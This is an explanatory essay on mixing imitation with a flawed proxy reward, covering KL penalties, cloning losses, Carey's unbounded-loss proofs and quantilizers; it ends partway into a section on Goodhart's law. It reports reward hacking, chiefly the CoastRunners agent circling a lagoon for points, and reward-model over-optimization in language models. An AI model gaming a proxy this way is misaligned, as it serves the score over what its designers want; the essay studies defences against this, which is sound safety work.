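# Mixing imitation with a flawed reward: unbounded losses, quantilizers and other ways to limit the risk

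## Proxy rewards, imitation and the ways of combining them

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the system to increase it. Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrations, which usually come from people. Many systems combine the two, most often by adding a weighted imitation term to the reward. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so the reward they use is only a proxy for it. One hope is that the imitation term will keep the system's behaviour sensible where the proxy is wrong. Whether it does depends heavily on how the two are combined.

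OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual example of a proxy going wrong, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards its points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that points would track good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats this as a case of reward shaping (giving extra reward for intermediate steps) where the points for targets changed which behaviour was optimal. The training worked in the sense that the agent became good at the task that the score measured.

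OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, because the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course and an imitator would do the same.

### The quantities involved

Write *a* for an action. An action can be large: a whole race, a few seconds of driving, a complete answer from a language model. The proxy reward U(a) is the score that the system learns to raise. The true reward V(a) is what the designers want, which the system cannot observe. The hidden cost is the gap between them,

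c(a) = U(a) − V(a),

or the amount by which the proxy overrates the action. For the circling boat, U is the game score, V is whatever score the performance deserves from someone who wanted a race, and c is most of the points. A negative c means that the proxy underrates an action.

The base distribution D describes acceptable behaviour: D(a) is the probability that a demonstrator, or a model that imitates the demonstrators, takes action *a*. P(a) is the same probability for the agent. The last quantity, k, is an upper limit on the average hidden cost of the demonstrators' own actions:

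E_D[c(a)] ≤ k,

where E_D means the average over actions from D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets the problem up this way, though with the opposite sign (his "implicit reward" I is −c), and calls demonstrations that meet the condition "k-adequate". His reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the reward, but must then show them in the demonstrations. Some condition of this kind is necessary. If any action at all might hide a disaster, no strategy can promise anything.

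Under this condition, an agent that only copies the demonstrators (P = D) loses at most k, on average, to errors in the proxy. But k is a limit on the average loss, so an action that demonstrators almost never take can cause an enormous loss that the proxy misses and still barely change that average.

### Why combine the two at all

An agent that imitates people picks up restraint that nobody thought to write down, but it also picks up their limits. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that DAGGER, an imitation algorithm that repeatedly asks an expert for corrections, can never learn to outperform the expert. Imitators also perform poorly in situations that the demonstrations do not cover, and are hard to steer towards a goal that no demonstrator pursued.

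A system that maximizes U can exceed every demonstrator. It will also tend to choose actions for which U is wrong, because an action whose U is far too high is quite likely to have the highest U of all. Carey's examples include simulated creatures, evolved to walk fast, that grew large legs and then fell over. Patching the reward by hand is slow when there are many undesirable behaviours to rule out, so Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, wanted to use demonstrations to rule them out instead.

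### Choosing one action by a weighted score

The simplest combination scores every available action and takes the one that maximizes

U(a) + λ log D(a).

The weight λ sets how much imitation matters. The logarithm is close to zero for common actions and falls towards minus infinity as D(a) approaches zero.

Rhinehart and colleagues used a rule of this form for simulated driving. They trained a model to estimate how likely an expert would be to follow any given path over the next four seconds, added the log-likelihood that the path achieved a goal, and searched for the path with the highest total. When they placed goals on the wrong side of the road, the car still drove towards them but stayed on the correct side. This is a fair example of how people hope such a mixture will work, with the experts' habits making up for a wrong goal.

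Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied the same idea to text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The method adds *w* times a reward model's score to the language model's score for each candidate token, and the greedy version picks the token with the highest total. Average reward rose by 19.56 percent over ordinary greedy decoding. When *w* became too large, the text lost coherence with its prompt, and past some point the average reward fell too. The method considers only the most likely tokens (ten in the main experiments with the LLaMA-7B model), so this cutoff, as well as *w*, limits how far the reward model can move the text away from what the language model would write.

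A rule that always takes the top-scoring action gives it probability 1, no matter how rarely a demonstrator would take it. Carey's proof that such rules can cause unbounded losses starts from this fact.

### Training on reward plus a cloning loss

Instead of scoring actions one by one, a designer can train a policy, the agent's rule for acting, on the reward and the demonstrations together:

maximize E_P[U(a)] + λ E_D[log P(a)].

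The second term increases as the agent assigns higher probability to the demonstrators' actions. Its negative is the behaviour-cloning loss, which implementations often replace with a similar loss.

Hester and colleagues did so in deep Q-learning from demonstrations, or DQfD, an algorithm for Atari games. Their agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. On the demonstration data, training adds a margin loss,

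max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, d).

Here *d* is the action the demonstrator took in that state, and the margin is zero for *d* and positive for all other actions. Minimizing the loss pushes the value of every other action below the demonstrator's by a margin. The purpose was to speed up learning. In 41 of 42 games, DQfD started with better scores than the same kind of learner without demonstrations, which took 83 million steps on average to catch up.

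Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, had a related problem. A simulated robot arm that gets a reward only when a block reaches its target will almost never stumble on success by moving at random. They collected 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and updated the policy along the gradient

λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L_BC,

where J is expected reward and L_BC is the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. They observed that the plain version ties the policy to the demonstrations and keeps it from improving much on them, and said that the margin loss in DQfD can make improvement impossible. (DQfD still beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games, so the tie is looser in practice than that suggests. The margin loss never applies to the data the agent generates for itself.) Their own fix was a "Q-filter",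 which applies the cloning loss only where the critic, the network that estimates future reward, rates the demonstrator's action above the agent's.

The Q-filter makes sense when the reward is correct. When the reward is flawed, the critic learns the flaw, and the filter switches imitation off wherever the error makes the agent's own action look better. Carey cites both algorithms as weighted sums that were not designed to handle errors in the reward and can incur arbitrarily severe losses when used for that purpose. Both groups assumed the task's reward was correct, so this is a limit on the algorithms' use, not a criticism of the work. The limit matters more for *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which used DQfD with a reward estimated from human judgments.

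### Reward minus a KL penalty

The form most familiar from language models is

maximize E_P[U(a)] − β KL(P‖D).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it builds on the probability ratio P(a)/D(a), which is how many times likelier the agent is to take an action than the base distribution is. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the agent's own actions:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a)).

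Suppose that human players race for the finish 99 percent of the time and circle the lagoon 1 percent of the time, while an agent does each half the time. The ratio for circling is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the ratio for racing is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The divergence is 0.5 × ln 50 + 0.5 × ln 0.505, or about 1.61 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Swapping P and D gives a different number and a different kind of pressure. KL(D‖P) averages over the demonstrators' actions instead of the agent's. Here are both for the same half-and-half agent, as circling becomes rarer among the humans:

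| Share of humans who circle | Probability ratio for circling | KL(P‖D) | KL(D‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| never | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |

KL(P‖D) is large when the agent does what demonstrators avoid. Such actions barely affect KL(D‖P), which becomes large when the agent stops doing something that demonstrators do. If experts at a junction turn left half the time and right half the time, an agent that always turns left has a KL(P‖D) of only 0.69 but an infinite KL(D‖P).

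The cloning loss equals KL(D‖P) plus a constant that depends only on the demonstrators. A policy trained with this loss can therefore spend half its time on something no human ever did and incur a penalty of 0.69λ, as long as it imitates the demonstrators the other half.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took the KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and others and applied it to a reward model, a network that predicts which text people would prefer. This is the recipe now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model supplies U and the original language model supplies D. They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, it stops the policy from moving out of the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks they relied on it for coherence, because they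 had asked people to judge only style. They also worked out what the ideal policy looks like under the penalty:

P(a) ∝ D(a) × exp(U(a)/β).

An action with D(a) = 0 therefore still has probability zero, whatever its proxy reward. The protection against other actions is only partial. With β = 1, if one human in a hundred circles, the agent circles half the time when circling has a proxy reward advantage of about 4.6 over racing. If one in ten thousand circles, the advantage must be about 9.2, so making the action a hundred times rarer only doubles the advantage required.

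*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, put both directions into one objective:

E[reward − β log(P/D)] + γ E[log P(pretraining text)].

The base D in the first part is a model trained on human-written demonstrations, and the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model. The γ term is a cloning loss on ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI's researchers added it because the reward training had made the models worse on public language benchmarks. It made little difference to which answers people preferred. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) still describes the penalty as the usual addition when fine-tuning a language model, and proposes weighting it by how certain the original model is.

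### Bounded scores and coin flips

A designer may instead reward the agent for looking like a demonstrator:

maximize E_P[U(a) + λ s(a)], with s(a) between 0 and 1.

The score *s* could come from a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behaviour. This idea comes from adversarial imitation, which Hester and colleagues describe as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks a reward function. They note that those methods, including one by Ho and Ermon in 2016, imitate without learning from task rewards. Adding U produces the mixture. Because *s* has a minimum, an agent that ignores the demonstrations entirely loses at most λ. If λ is 10 and circling the lagoon earns 11 points more than racing, the agent circles, whether one human in a hundred would do that or none would.

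The remaining form is a coin flip. With probability 1 − α the agent copies the base distribution, and with probability α it takes the action *m* with the highest proxy reward:

P = (1 − α) D + α (always *m*).

The coin flip appears mainly as a tool of analysis. Carey uses a similar split in a proof, dividing an arbitrary strategy into a part that copies D and a remainder. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the coin flip to show how KL divergence treats rare outputs. When α is small but much larger than D(m), the divergence is approximately α log(α/D(m)). They searched for a string of tokens that a reward model would score highly and found one with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. A policy that copies Llama 2 for 99 percent of its answers and produces this string for the other 1 percent has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, although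 its probability ratio for the string has about 580 digits.

The coin-flip agent's behaviour is therefore mostly ordinary, and copying adds at most (1 − α)k to its expected hidden cost. The rest of that cost is α c(m). If demonstrators never take *m*, the demonstrations don't limit this term, however small α is.

### What "unbounded loss" means

The loss is the agent's expected hidden cost, E_P[c(a)]. It is unbounded if, for any number, some hidden cost that satisfies the assumptions makes the loss exceed that number. The assumptions stay fixed, and only the error in the proxy varies.

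In the racing example, let k = 1 and assume honest racing has no hidden cost. If one human in a hundred circles, circling can have a hidden cost of up to 100 before the human average exceeds 1, and the half-and-half agent can lose up to 50. If one in ten thousand circles, the hidden cost can reach 10,000 and the agent's loss 5,000, a bound few people would find reassuring. In both cases the limit on the loss is the probability ratio times k. If no human circles, the loss has no limit, because the cost of circling never enters the average that k restricts. A quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base distribution, avoids the unbounded case by capping the ratio directly.

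This doesn't mean that a particular system will suffer such a loss. The worst case assumes, in effect, an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then places the reward's errors where they do the most damage, but errors in real rewards come from oversights and limited data, and may be harmless. Many tasks also have a worst possible outcome, such as the lowest score in a game, which limits the loss. That limit comes from the task and would apply equally to an agent with no imitation term.

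## Worst-case proofs: why a weighted sum can lose without limit

Ryan Carey argued in 2019 that an agent that mixes reward and imitation in a weighted sum can lose without limit when the reward is wrong. In a post, *When to use quantilization*, he wrote that "any common scheme, and any remotely similar scheme" can settle on one fixed action and have unbounded loss. In his paper, he claimed this only of "some algorithms". The paper is right, but the post's claim is too strong, because the KL penalty used on language models keeps the loss finite as long as the proxy reward has a maximum. Even so, the finite limit is often far too large to be reassuring, and several other mixtures have no limit.

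### The robust reward problem

Carey calls his setting a robust reward problem. The agent knows U and D, but all it knows about the hidden cost is the limit k on its average. Carey judges each distribution P that the agent might choose by its result under the least favourable c:

min over c of E_P[U(a) − c(a)], where E_D[c(a)] ≤ k.

In the simplest case, the proxy never underrates an action, so c(a) ≥ 0. The designers may have forgotten a harm, but not a benefit. Carey credits the main theorem for this case to Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. If human traders almost never cause crashes, crashes add little to the average of c under D, however large c is for a single crash.

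### Where the worst error falls

Think of k as a budget that an adversary spends on errors. Putting a hidden cost of size c(a) on action *a* uses up D(a) × c(a) of the budget, so errors on rare actions are cheap. If the adversary spends everything on one action, the hidden cost there can reach k/D(a). The agent takes that action with probability P(a), and its expected loss is

P(a) × k/D(a),

or k times the probability ratio. The adversary naturally picks the action with the largest ratio. Spreading the budget over several actions can't do more damage than that, as a line of algebra shows. Write R for the largest ratio. Then

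E_P[c(a)] = Σ D(a) × [P(a)/D(a)] × c(a) ≤ R × Σ D(a) c(a) ≤ R × k.

So the worst expected hidden cost of any agent is exactly kR. For an agent that copies the demonstrators, R = 1 and the worst case is k. (If the proxy can also underrate actions by up to some amount *u*, the same argument gives kR + (R − 1)u. If *u* has no limit, only exact copying is safe.)

Carey's Theorem 6b covers an agent that sometimes takes an action *a* that the demonstrators never take, like the boat that circles although no human does. The proof sets the hidden cost to *m* on that action and to zero everywhere else. The average cost under D stays at zero, but the agent's expected loss, P(a) × m, grows without limit as *m* increases.

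This problem arises easily when actions are continuous. A human driver's steering angles are spread over a continuous range, so D gives each exact angle probability 0. A controller that computes one exact angle takes that angle with probability 1, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. Carey concludes that in this setting every algorithm that chooses one action to maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation has unbounded loss, whatever the weight. Even a controller that ignores the reward and always picks the most typical human angle has the same infinite ratio.

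That last case relies on an adversary who can put a catastrophe at an angle of 3.1416 degrees and nothing at 3.1417, which is unrealistic for driving. If the hidden cost instead has to stay roughly constant over steps of one hundredth of the range, and the demonstrators are spread evenly, a controller with one steering angle has an effective ratio of 100, which is perhaps tolerable. But a robot arm with seven joints has a ratio of 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, so assuming a smooth cost answers Carey's argument for the simplest systems but not for those with many dimensions. Text has the same problem, even though its options are discrete. If a language model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a system that always returns it has a ratio of 10³⁰.

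Of the two published algorithms that Carey criticizes, the argument applies as it stands only to the robot-arm policy of Nair and colleagues, which outputs one continuous action in each state. Hester and colleagues' Atari agent chooses among a small set of joystick moves, so the ratio for a move at any one step is finite as long as the demonstrators sometimes make that move.

### One flawed action in a million

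An example with finitely many actions shows what the weight can and can't do. Let k = 1. Each of 1,000 ordinary actions has probability about 0.001 under D and no hidden cost, and their proxy rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 10. Demonstrators take one further action, the flawed one, one time in a million. Its proxy reward is 100 and its hidden cost is 1,000,000. The average hidden cost under D is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1, exactly the limit k. Demonstrators average about 5 on the proxy and about 4 on the true reward.

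Start with the agent that takes the action with the highest U(a) + λ log D(a). The natural logarithm of 10⁻⁶ is −13.8 and that of 0.001 is −6.9, so the scores to compare are

flawed action: 100 − 13.8λ
best ordinary action: 10 − 6.9λ.

The agent takes the flawed action while 6.9λ is less than 90, which means until λ exceeds about 13. After that, it always takes the ordinary action with a proxy reward of 10. This is harmless in the example, but a demonstrator takes that action only once in a thousand times, and an adversary who knew the agent's rule would move the whole budget to it, for a loss of 1,000. Raising λ further doesn't change the agent's choice, because all the ordinary actions are equally common.

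(The post prints this rule with the wrong sign, as U(a) − λ log D(a). Since log D(a) is negative, that version would pay the agent for choosing rare actions, and the flawed action would score 100 + 13.8λ. Carey clearly meant a plus.)

The trouble comes from the logarithm. An action with base probability D(a) loses λ log(1/D(a)) from its score, while the harm it may hide grows as 1/D(a). If the flawed action becomes a thousand times rarer, its score falls by another 6.9λ and its possible hidden cost becomes a thousand times larger. With λ = 1, the agent goes on choosing it until D(a) drops below about 10⁻⁴², and by then it could hide a cost of 10⁴². In general this agent will prefer action *a* to action *b* only if

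1/D(a) ≤ (1/D(b)) × exp((U(a) − U(b))/λ).

So with finitely many actions and a bounded proxy, the loss is limited, but the limit grows exponentially with the proxy's advantage divided by λ. On a continuum of actions, 1/D(b) is infinite for every alternative, so the inequality puts no limit on the loss.

### The KL penalty

An agent trained with a KL penalty doesn't land on one action. A short derivation gives the ideal policy that Ziegler and colleagues worked out. Define

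Z = Σ D(a) exp(U(a)/β) and P\*(a) = D(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms of the second formula and rearranging gives U(a) = β log(P\*(a)/D(a)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms in D cancel:

E_P[U(a)] − β KL(P‖D) = β log Z − β KL(P‖P\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is P\*.

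In the example with β = 1, the flawed action has weight 10⁻⁶ × e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10³⁷, while the thousand ordinary actions have a combined weight of about 2,200. The agent takes an ordinary action with probability about 8 × 10⁻³⁵ and otherwise takes the flawed one, so its expected hidden cost is almost exactly a million.

Yet there is a ceiling. The probability ratio of any action is exp(U(a)/β)/Z. Z is an average of exponentials under D, and an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so Z ≥ exp(mean U/β). Hence

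worst expected hidden cost ≤ k × exp((max U − mean U)/β),

where the mean is the demonstrators' average proxy reward. No adversary who respects the budget can beat this, however rare the action they pick and whether or not the actions form a continuum. The flaw in Carey's broader statement lies here: a KL-penalized agent spreads its probability, and with a bounded proxy it never exceeds a fixed multiple of D.

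How reassuring the ceiling is depends on β. In the example, the gap between the maximum and the mean is 95, so with β = 1 the multiple is e⁹⁵, about 10⁴¹. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) also found in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the ratio under a KL penalty is exponential in general. They replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which uses the square of the ratio instead of its logarithm. The ratio then grows only in proportion to the range of the reward divided by β.

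If U has no maximum, neither does the ratio, because some action will always have a U large enough to push the ratio past any given number. When the errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can even reach such actions with almost no increase in KL. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its reward always has a maximum. That offers little protection if the maximum is far larger than β.

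Language models build their answers token by token, and the ceiling carries over to whole answers. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, describes the known result: when rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, and each action leads to one definite next state, the best KL-penalized policy gives every sequence at most e^(H/β) times its base probability. Text generation fits, because adding a given token always produces the same longer text. The argument fails when the environment is random. For a single definite path the expected values of successive states cancel, leaving only the total reward, but under randomness the expected value of the next state differs from the value of the state that actually occurs, and these differences pile up. Liu proves a weaker substitute. If the agent brings about some event with probability *p*,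 then the base policy brings it about with probability at least

e^(−c₁H/β) × p^(1 + c₂H/β),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The permitted ratio now grows as the event becomes rarer, so this result no longer puts one ceiling over all events, and Liu shows that some environments do require a power of this kind.

### The cloning loss, the bounded score and the coin flip

A cloning loss looks like a close relative of the KL penalty and gives much weaker protection. The objective is E_P[U(a)] + λ E_D[log P(a)]. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so U(a) + λD(a)/P(a) must equal the same number τ for every action. Solving for P gives

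P(a) = λ D(a) / (τ − U(a)),

with τ above every U(a) and chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derive this formula and set it beside the exponential one for the KL penalty.

With λ = 1 in the example, τ must be just above 100. Each ordinary action then has probability 0.001/(100 − U(a)), or about 0.00001. The thousand ordinary actions together have a probability of 1.05 percent, and the flawed action has 98.9 percent. The expected hidden loss is about 989,000.

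Now make the flawed action rarer. Nothing in the sum for the ordinary actions changes, so the flawed action keeps its 98.9 percent when its base probability is one in a billion, and also when it is zero. The ratio therefore has no limit, although U never exceeds 100. A maximum on the proxy is enough to make a KL-penalized agent's loss finite, but it isn't enough here. The weight must also exceed the gap between the maximum and the mean of U, in which case Jensen's inequality limits the ratio to

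λ / (λ − (max U − mean U)).

In the example, the threshold weight is about 95. Below that, the flawed action is worth taking for the agent even if no demonstrator has ever taken it.

Grill and colleagues, who were studying DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero rather than safety, showed that its search approximately solves this same objective. D is the neural network's first guess about good moves, and U is the search's value estimates. The weight λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, which suits board games because the value estimates improve with search. But if D were a model of human behaviour meant to rule out bad actions, it would give less protection the longer the search ran. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses the same objective and finds the best policy with Newton's method, a standard way to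 solve an equation numerically.

The bounded score fails more simply. Suppose the classifier behind it is perfect, giving 1 to ordinary actions and 0 to the flawed one. When λ is below 90, the flawed action still has the highest weighted sum, however rare it is, so Theorem 6b applies. When λ is above 90, the agent always takes the best ordinary action, which gives a ratio of 1,000.

With α = 0.01, the coin-flip agent takes the flawed action 1 percent of the time, and its expected hidden cost is about 10,000. Its KL divergence from the demonstrators is only 0.08 nats, so anyone monitoring the divergence would see almost no sign of this cost.

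Carey's claim therefore holds only as his paper words it, but it still covers many cases. The loss is unbounded for any agent that makes a single deterministic choice from a continuum, whatever the weight and the range of the proxy. Under a KL penalty, the loss is unbounded if the proxy is unbounded. For the coin flip, and for the cloning loss and the bounded score at small weights, it can be unbounded even with a bounded proxy and finitely many actions, because these agents will take an action that no demonstrator takes.

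The post's version is still partly defensible, because the ceiling for the KL penalty applies when the agent samples from the exact optimum. If someone trains a language model with a KL penalty but then always takes its most likely token, the system returns one fixed answer to each prompt, and its ratio is one over the base model's probability of that answer.

### How large the weight has to be

Perhaps the designer just needs a bigger weight. Suppose they want to keep the largest ratio to 10, which limits the expected hidden cost to 10k. Here is what each form requires in the example, beside the results for the small weights above:

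| Form | Weight tried first | Chance of the flawed action | Weight that keeps the ratio to 10 | Average proxy reward at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, by U + λ log D | λ = 1 | 100% | none | – |
| One action, by a bounded score | λ = 1 | 100% | none | – |
| Coin flip | α = 0.01 | 1% | α = 0.000009 | 5.00 |
| Cloning loss | λ = 1 | 98.9% | λ ≈ 105 | 5.08 |
| KL penalty | β = 1 | almost 100% | β ≈ 41 | 5.20 |

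Limiting the ratio to 10 with a KL penalty means setting exp(95/β) equal to 10, which gives β = 95/2.303, or about 41. At that weight the policy is nearly flat over ordinary actions, and the average proxy reward is 5.2, compared with 5.0 for plain copying. Because the same β applies to every action, a penalty strong enough to hold back the one action with a proxy reward of 100 also suppresses the effect of the differences between 0 and 10 that the designer wanted the agent to use. A quantilizer with the same limit on its ratio gets an average proxy reward of about 9.5.

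At β = 41 the agent takes the flawed action ten times as often as the demonstrators do, so its expected hidden cost is 10 and its average true reward is about −4.8, compared with about 4 for copying them. No finite β beats copying in this example. Even for large β, moving away from the demonstrators raises the proxy reward by only about 8/β and the hidden cost by about 95/β.

A designer would also have to know the size of the error in advance. The required β grows with the flawed action's proxy reward, while everything else in the example stays the same:

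| Proxy reward of the flawed action | β that keeps the ratio to 10 | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 41 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 432 | 5.0 |

Suppose a designer chooses β = 41 because the worst error found in testing scored 100. If the agent later finds an action that scores 1,000, it will take that action more than 99.99 percent of the time. The ratio depends exponentially on the score, so the protection fails abruptly, without warning. If the designer knew how high the flawed actions scored, they could correct the reward instead.

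### Capping the proxy

The designer can also shrink the gap between the maximum and the mean by capping the proxy reward. Suppose the designer knows that ordinary actions never score above 10 and treats every higher score as 10. The flawed action then ties with the best ordinary one, though its hidden cost falls by only 90, to 999,910. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the largest ratio is e¹⁰ divided by about 2,200, or almost exactly 10. Without the cap, keeping the ratio that low required β = 41, which gave an average proxy reward of 5.2 instead of 9.0. With the cloning loss at λ = 1, the cap reduces the expected hidden cost from 989,000 to about 300.

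Kwa and colleagues also recommend a bounded reward as one way to prevent the failure they study. They warn that if the designer caps the policy's average reward instead of the reward of each action, the agent can reach the cap by occasionally taking an extreme action. In the example, the policy that gets an average reward of 10 with the smallest KL divergence takes the flawed action about 4 percent of the time, which is 43,000 times as often as a demonstrator does.

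A reader of *When to use quantilization* asked whether the idea came down to pass/fail grading, using the example of teachers paid by their students' test scores. With a pass mark, good teachers who expect to pass anyway have no reason to teach to the test. According to the reply, quantilization would instead mean choosing a teacher at random from those above the mark, which works if the existing teachers have only a limited amount of "counterfeit performance". Once teachers know about the mark and respond to it, nothing guarantees that the amount stays limited.

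A cap that is too low wastes ability, because the agent has no reason to look for honest work that scores above it. If the cap is too high, much of the gap remains. With a cap at 50, for instance, the designer still needs a β of about 19. A cap also doesn't limit the ratio of an agent that always makes the same choice. In the example, log D breaks the tie in favour of the ordinary action with a score of 10, so the agent always takes that action, at a ratio of 1,000. If the actions formed a continuum, the ratio would be infinite even with a cap.

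## Worst-case proofs: what quantilizers guarantee

Capping the proxy reward still lets an agent put all its probability on one rare action. A quantilizer instead limits how many times more likely an action can be than under the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in an online post in September 2015 and then in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her proofs show that no other way of mixing reward and imitation has a better worst case, but this result depends heavily on the condition that the proxy only ever overrates actions. A quantilizer is also useful only if disasters are much rarer in the base distribution than the successes the designer wants.

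### The procedure

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q greater than 0 and at most 1. To choose an action, it

1. ranks all the actions by proxy reward, from best to worst;
2. goes down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under D, until the total reaches q;
3. draws one of the actions it has passed, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

If the last action would push the total above q, the quantilizer counts only the part of its probability that fits. Every other selected action has probability

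Q(a) = D(a)/q,

and the actions further down the ranking have probability zero.

At q = 1 the quantilizer keeps all of the demonstrators' actions, so it copies the demonstrators. As q approaches 0, it picks the action with the highest proxy reward among those that demonstrators sometimes take. An ordinary maximizer chooses differently when the highest-scoring action is outside that set. If no human player ever circles the lagoon in the boat race, a quantilizer never circles it either, whatever the value of q.

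### The limit on the loss, and why nothing beats it

No action is more than 1/q times likelier under the quantilizer than under D. If hidden costs are never negative, it follows that

E_Q[c(a)] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c(a)]/q ≤ k/q.

So a 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top tenth of the base distribution, has at most ten times the demonstrators' expected hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

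Many other agents also keep their ratios within the cap of 1/q, including one that copies the demonstrators, but the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy reward of them all. Suppose an agent respects the cap but gives some probability to an action outside the top fraction. The capped probabilities of the top fraction add up to exactly 1, so at least one better action must still be below its cap. Moving probability from the worse action to the better one, up to that cap, never lowers the average proxy reward. Once no such move remains, the agent has filled the best actions to their caps, as a quantilizer does.

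This can be combined with the earlier result that any agent's worst expected hidden cost is k times its largest probability ratio, R. Compared with that agent, the quantilizer with q = 1/R has no higher a worst-case hidden cost and at least as high a proxy reward, so it guarantees at least as much true reward. A designer who knows that the proxy only overrates actions, and who cares about the worst case, therefore needs to consider only quantilizers and choose q.

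In the example with a thousand ordinary actions and one flawed one, the top tenth of D consists of the flawed action and roughly the hundred best ordinary ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each of these ten times as likely, so the flawed action's probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. The expected hidden cost is then 10, the most that k/q allows, and the average proxy reward is about 9.5. A KL penalty with the same tenfold limit on any action's increase in probability achieves an average proxy reward of only 5.2. It makes the flawed action ten times as likely but multiplies the probability of every ordinary action by only about 0.9 to 1.1, so the only action it favors strongly is the one the designer least wants.

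The quantilizer also uses only the ranking of the actions, so the ratio is the same whether the flawed action scores 20, 100 or 1,000. Under the KL penalty, the weight had to rise with that score.

### Choosing q

A ratio of 10 is a poor choice in this example, all the same. The quantilizer's average true reward at q = 0.1 is 9.5 − 10, or about −0.5, and copying the demonstrators gets 4. A larger q does better than either:

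| q | Average proxy reward | Expected hidden cost | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 5.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 0.45 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 100 | −90 |

There is a simple rule for finding the best q. The true reward that a quantilizer guarantees is

(Σ D(a) U(a) − k) / q,

where the sum runs over the selected actions. This is their average proxy reward with k taken off the total before dividing. Adding one more action to an average raises it only if the new action scores above the current average. The designer should therefore go down the ranking until the next action's proxy reward falls below the guarantee so far. In the example, this happens at a proxy reward of about 5.5, where q is about 0.45.

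The rule also shows when to give up on quantilizing. If k is large, the guarantee starts out so low that the rule selects everything, and the best agent copies the demonstrators. In the example this happens once k reaches 5. A q close to 0 is never best when k is above zero, as long as the demonstrators' average proxy reward is finite. As q shrinks, the sum in the numerator approaches zero but k stays fixed, so dividing by q makes the guarantee hugely negative.

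The designer has to know k, but demonstrations provide little information about it. A thousand demonstrations without a disaster are statistically compatible with a disaster rate of up to about 0.3 percent. If a disaster has a hidden cost of a million, k could be as high as 3,000. But underestimating k raises the worst-case hidden cost only in proportion to the error. A designer who believes that k is 0.05 would choose q = 0.1 and expect a true reward of at least 9. If k is really 1, twenty times higher, the worst-case hidden cost is also twenty times higher, at 10 instead of 0.5.

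*MONA* (2025), which proposes a different defence against multi-step reward hacking, lists quantilization in a table of alternatives. According to the table, quantilization works when the distribution of returns is reliable, but "good enough" is hard to assess. The boat race would be one of the easier cases, since *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) suggests that a quantilizer would probably need to give up only about 20 percent of the score to choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

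### Why the choice is random

In January 2016 Taylor gave a second account of quantilizers, which explains why they draw at random from good actions even though the agent knows which one scores best. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target.

Suppose the proxy is accurate on average over the base distribution, in the sense that

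E_D[|U(a) − V(a)|] ≤ k.

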